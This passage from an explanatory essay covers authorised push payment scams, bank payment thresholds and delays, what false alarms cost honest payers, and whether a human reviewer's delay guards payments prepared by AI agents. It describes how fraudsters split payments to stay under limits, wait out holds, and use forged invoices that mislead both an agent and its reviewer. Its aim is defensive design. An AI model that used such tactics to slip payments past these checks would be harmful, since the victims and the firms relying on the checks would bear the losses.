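A criminal who knows about a threshold can ask for several payments below it. A fraudster would need at least 75 payments of less than $10,000 each to take the $740,000 that Heitin lost. Moore regards the need for so many payments as a partial success for the defence, because it slows the theft and gives the bank more chances to notice. A monthly limit on the total sent to new payees would be a stronger defence.

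British scams already involve more payments than they used to. According to the *APP Fraud report 2025* (2025), victims of romance scams make about ten payments on average before they or their bank realise what is happening, twice as many as five years earlier. Frontier Economics also found some evidence that fraudsters were asking for several smaller payments instead of one large one. Fraudsters may be responding to banks' controls, but they may also just keep asking for more once a victim trusts them.

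Criminals can also wait for a delay to end. Someone posing as a Dutch bank employee could tell the victim to raise the limit in the morning and call back in the afternoon. The wait still puts the fraud at risk, because the victim has four hours to speak to someone else. But a romance fraudster who has been writing to a victim for months can easily wait another four days.

### What delays cost honest payers

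Banks hold many payments that turn out to be genuine. In 2021, about one Faster Payment in 10,000 was an APP scam that got through. UK Finance doesn't count the scams that banks stopped. Assuming banks stopped about as many as got through, between 75% and 95% of alerts would have been false alarms.

UK Finance assumed that one in ten of these alerts might need a hold past the next business day, which works out at one payment in 5,000 to 25,000. (UK Finance's own figure is less than one in a million, but this doesn't follow from its percentages.) Frontier Economics found that stronger fraud controls had added friction for some customers, mainly on high-risk payments, but saw little evidence of wider harm. The use of Faster Payments kept growing.

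An average like this hides the occasional large loss. In a 2026 case, a customer in New Zealand asked a bank to transfer $500,000 to buy gold, and the bank refused to send the money while it checked for fraud. The exchange rate moved in the meantime, so the gold cost more. The country's Banking Ombudsman found that the bank was entitled to check and did not uphold the complaint about the delay, according to Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*, though the customer accepted $1,500 from the bank for how it had communicated the reason for the delay.

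A British customer would probably have fared no better. The bank must cover any interest or charges that result from the hold, but according to the Treasury's memorandum, it does not have to cover a missed investment gain. The rule gives banks some reason to hold payments sparingly, but the customer still bears what may be the largest loss.

UK Finance suggested that a customer harmed by a delay could ask the bank to lift it. But a scam victim is likely to make the same request just as sincerely. The bank therefore has to check the reason for the payment with someone else, or at least by a means the fraudster doesn't control.

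### Why an agent's reviewer is in a different position

In an APP scam, the fraudster has deceived the person who could cancel the payment. The fraudster may also have told the victim to expect a call from the bank and to lie to it. A longer wait therefore often achieves little by itself, so British banks bring in police officers and relatives.

When an agent prepares a payment from a forged invoice, the fraudster has misled the agent, not the reviewer. The reviewer has not spent months talking to the fraudster and has no romance or investment to defend, so is closer to the son who visits the next day than to the father who wants to pay. A manager who learns that an account number is wrong will normally cancel the payment. The weak results of short waits against scams are therefore not good evidence that short waits would fail with agents.

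The difference disappears if the reviewer relies on the same false information as the agent. A manager who checks the payment against the forged invoice will find that they match. Criminals already deceive companies' staff this way, often with emails that appear to come from a supplier or a senior manager. Americans reported average losses of $127,606 from such *business email compromise*, nearly four times the average for the scams Moore hopes to prevent. Moore lists it among the frauds that a delay set up in advance is unlikely to stop. Delaying the office agent's payment is useful if someone uses the time to check with the real supplier.

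Senior reviewers can be deceived too. At Moore's workshop, Luca Allodi mentioned Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas, which lost all its funds after a fraudster deceived its chief executive. A second reviewer would need the authority to refuse a payment the chief executive wants to make.

A firm also cannot rely on its bank to hold an agent's bad payment. The British power applies when the bank suspects that someone has deceived the payer, so it does not cover an agent that misreads an account number on a genuine invoice. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out of the rule, and the reimbursement scheme covers only individuals, very small businesses and charities. The firm has to build the wait into its own runtime, where it can apply to the agent's mistakes as well as to fraud.
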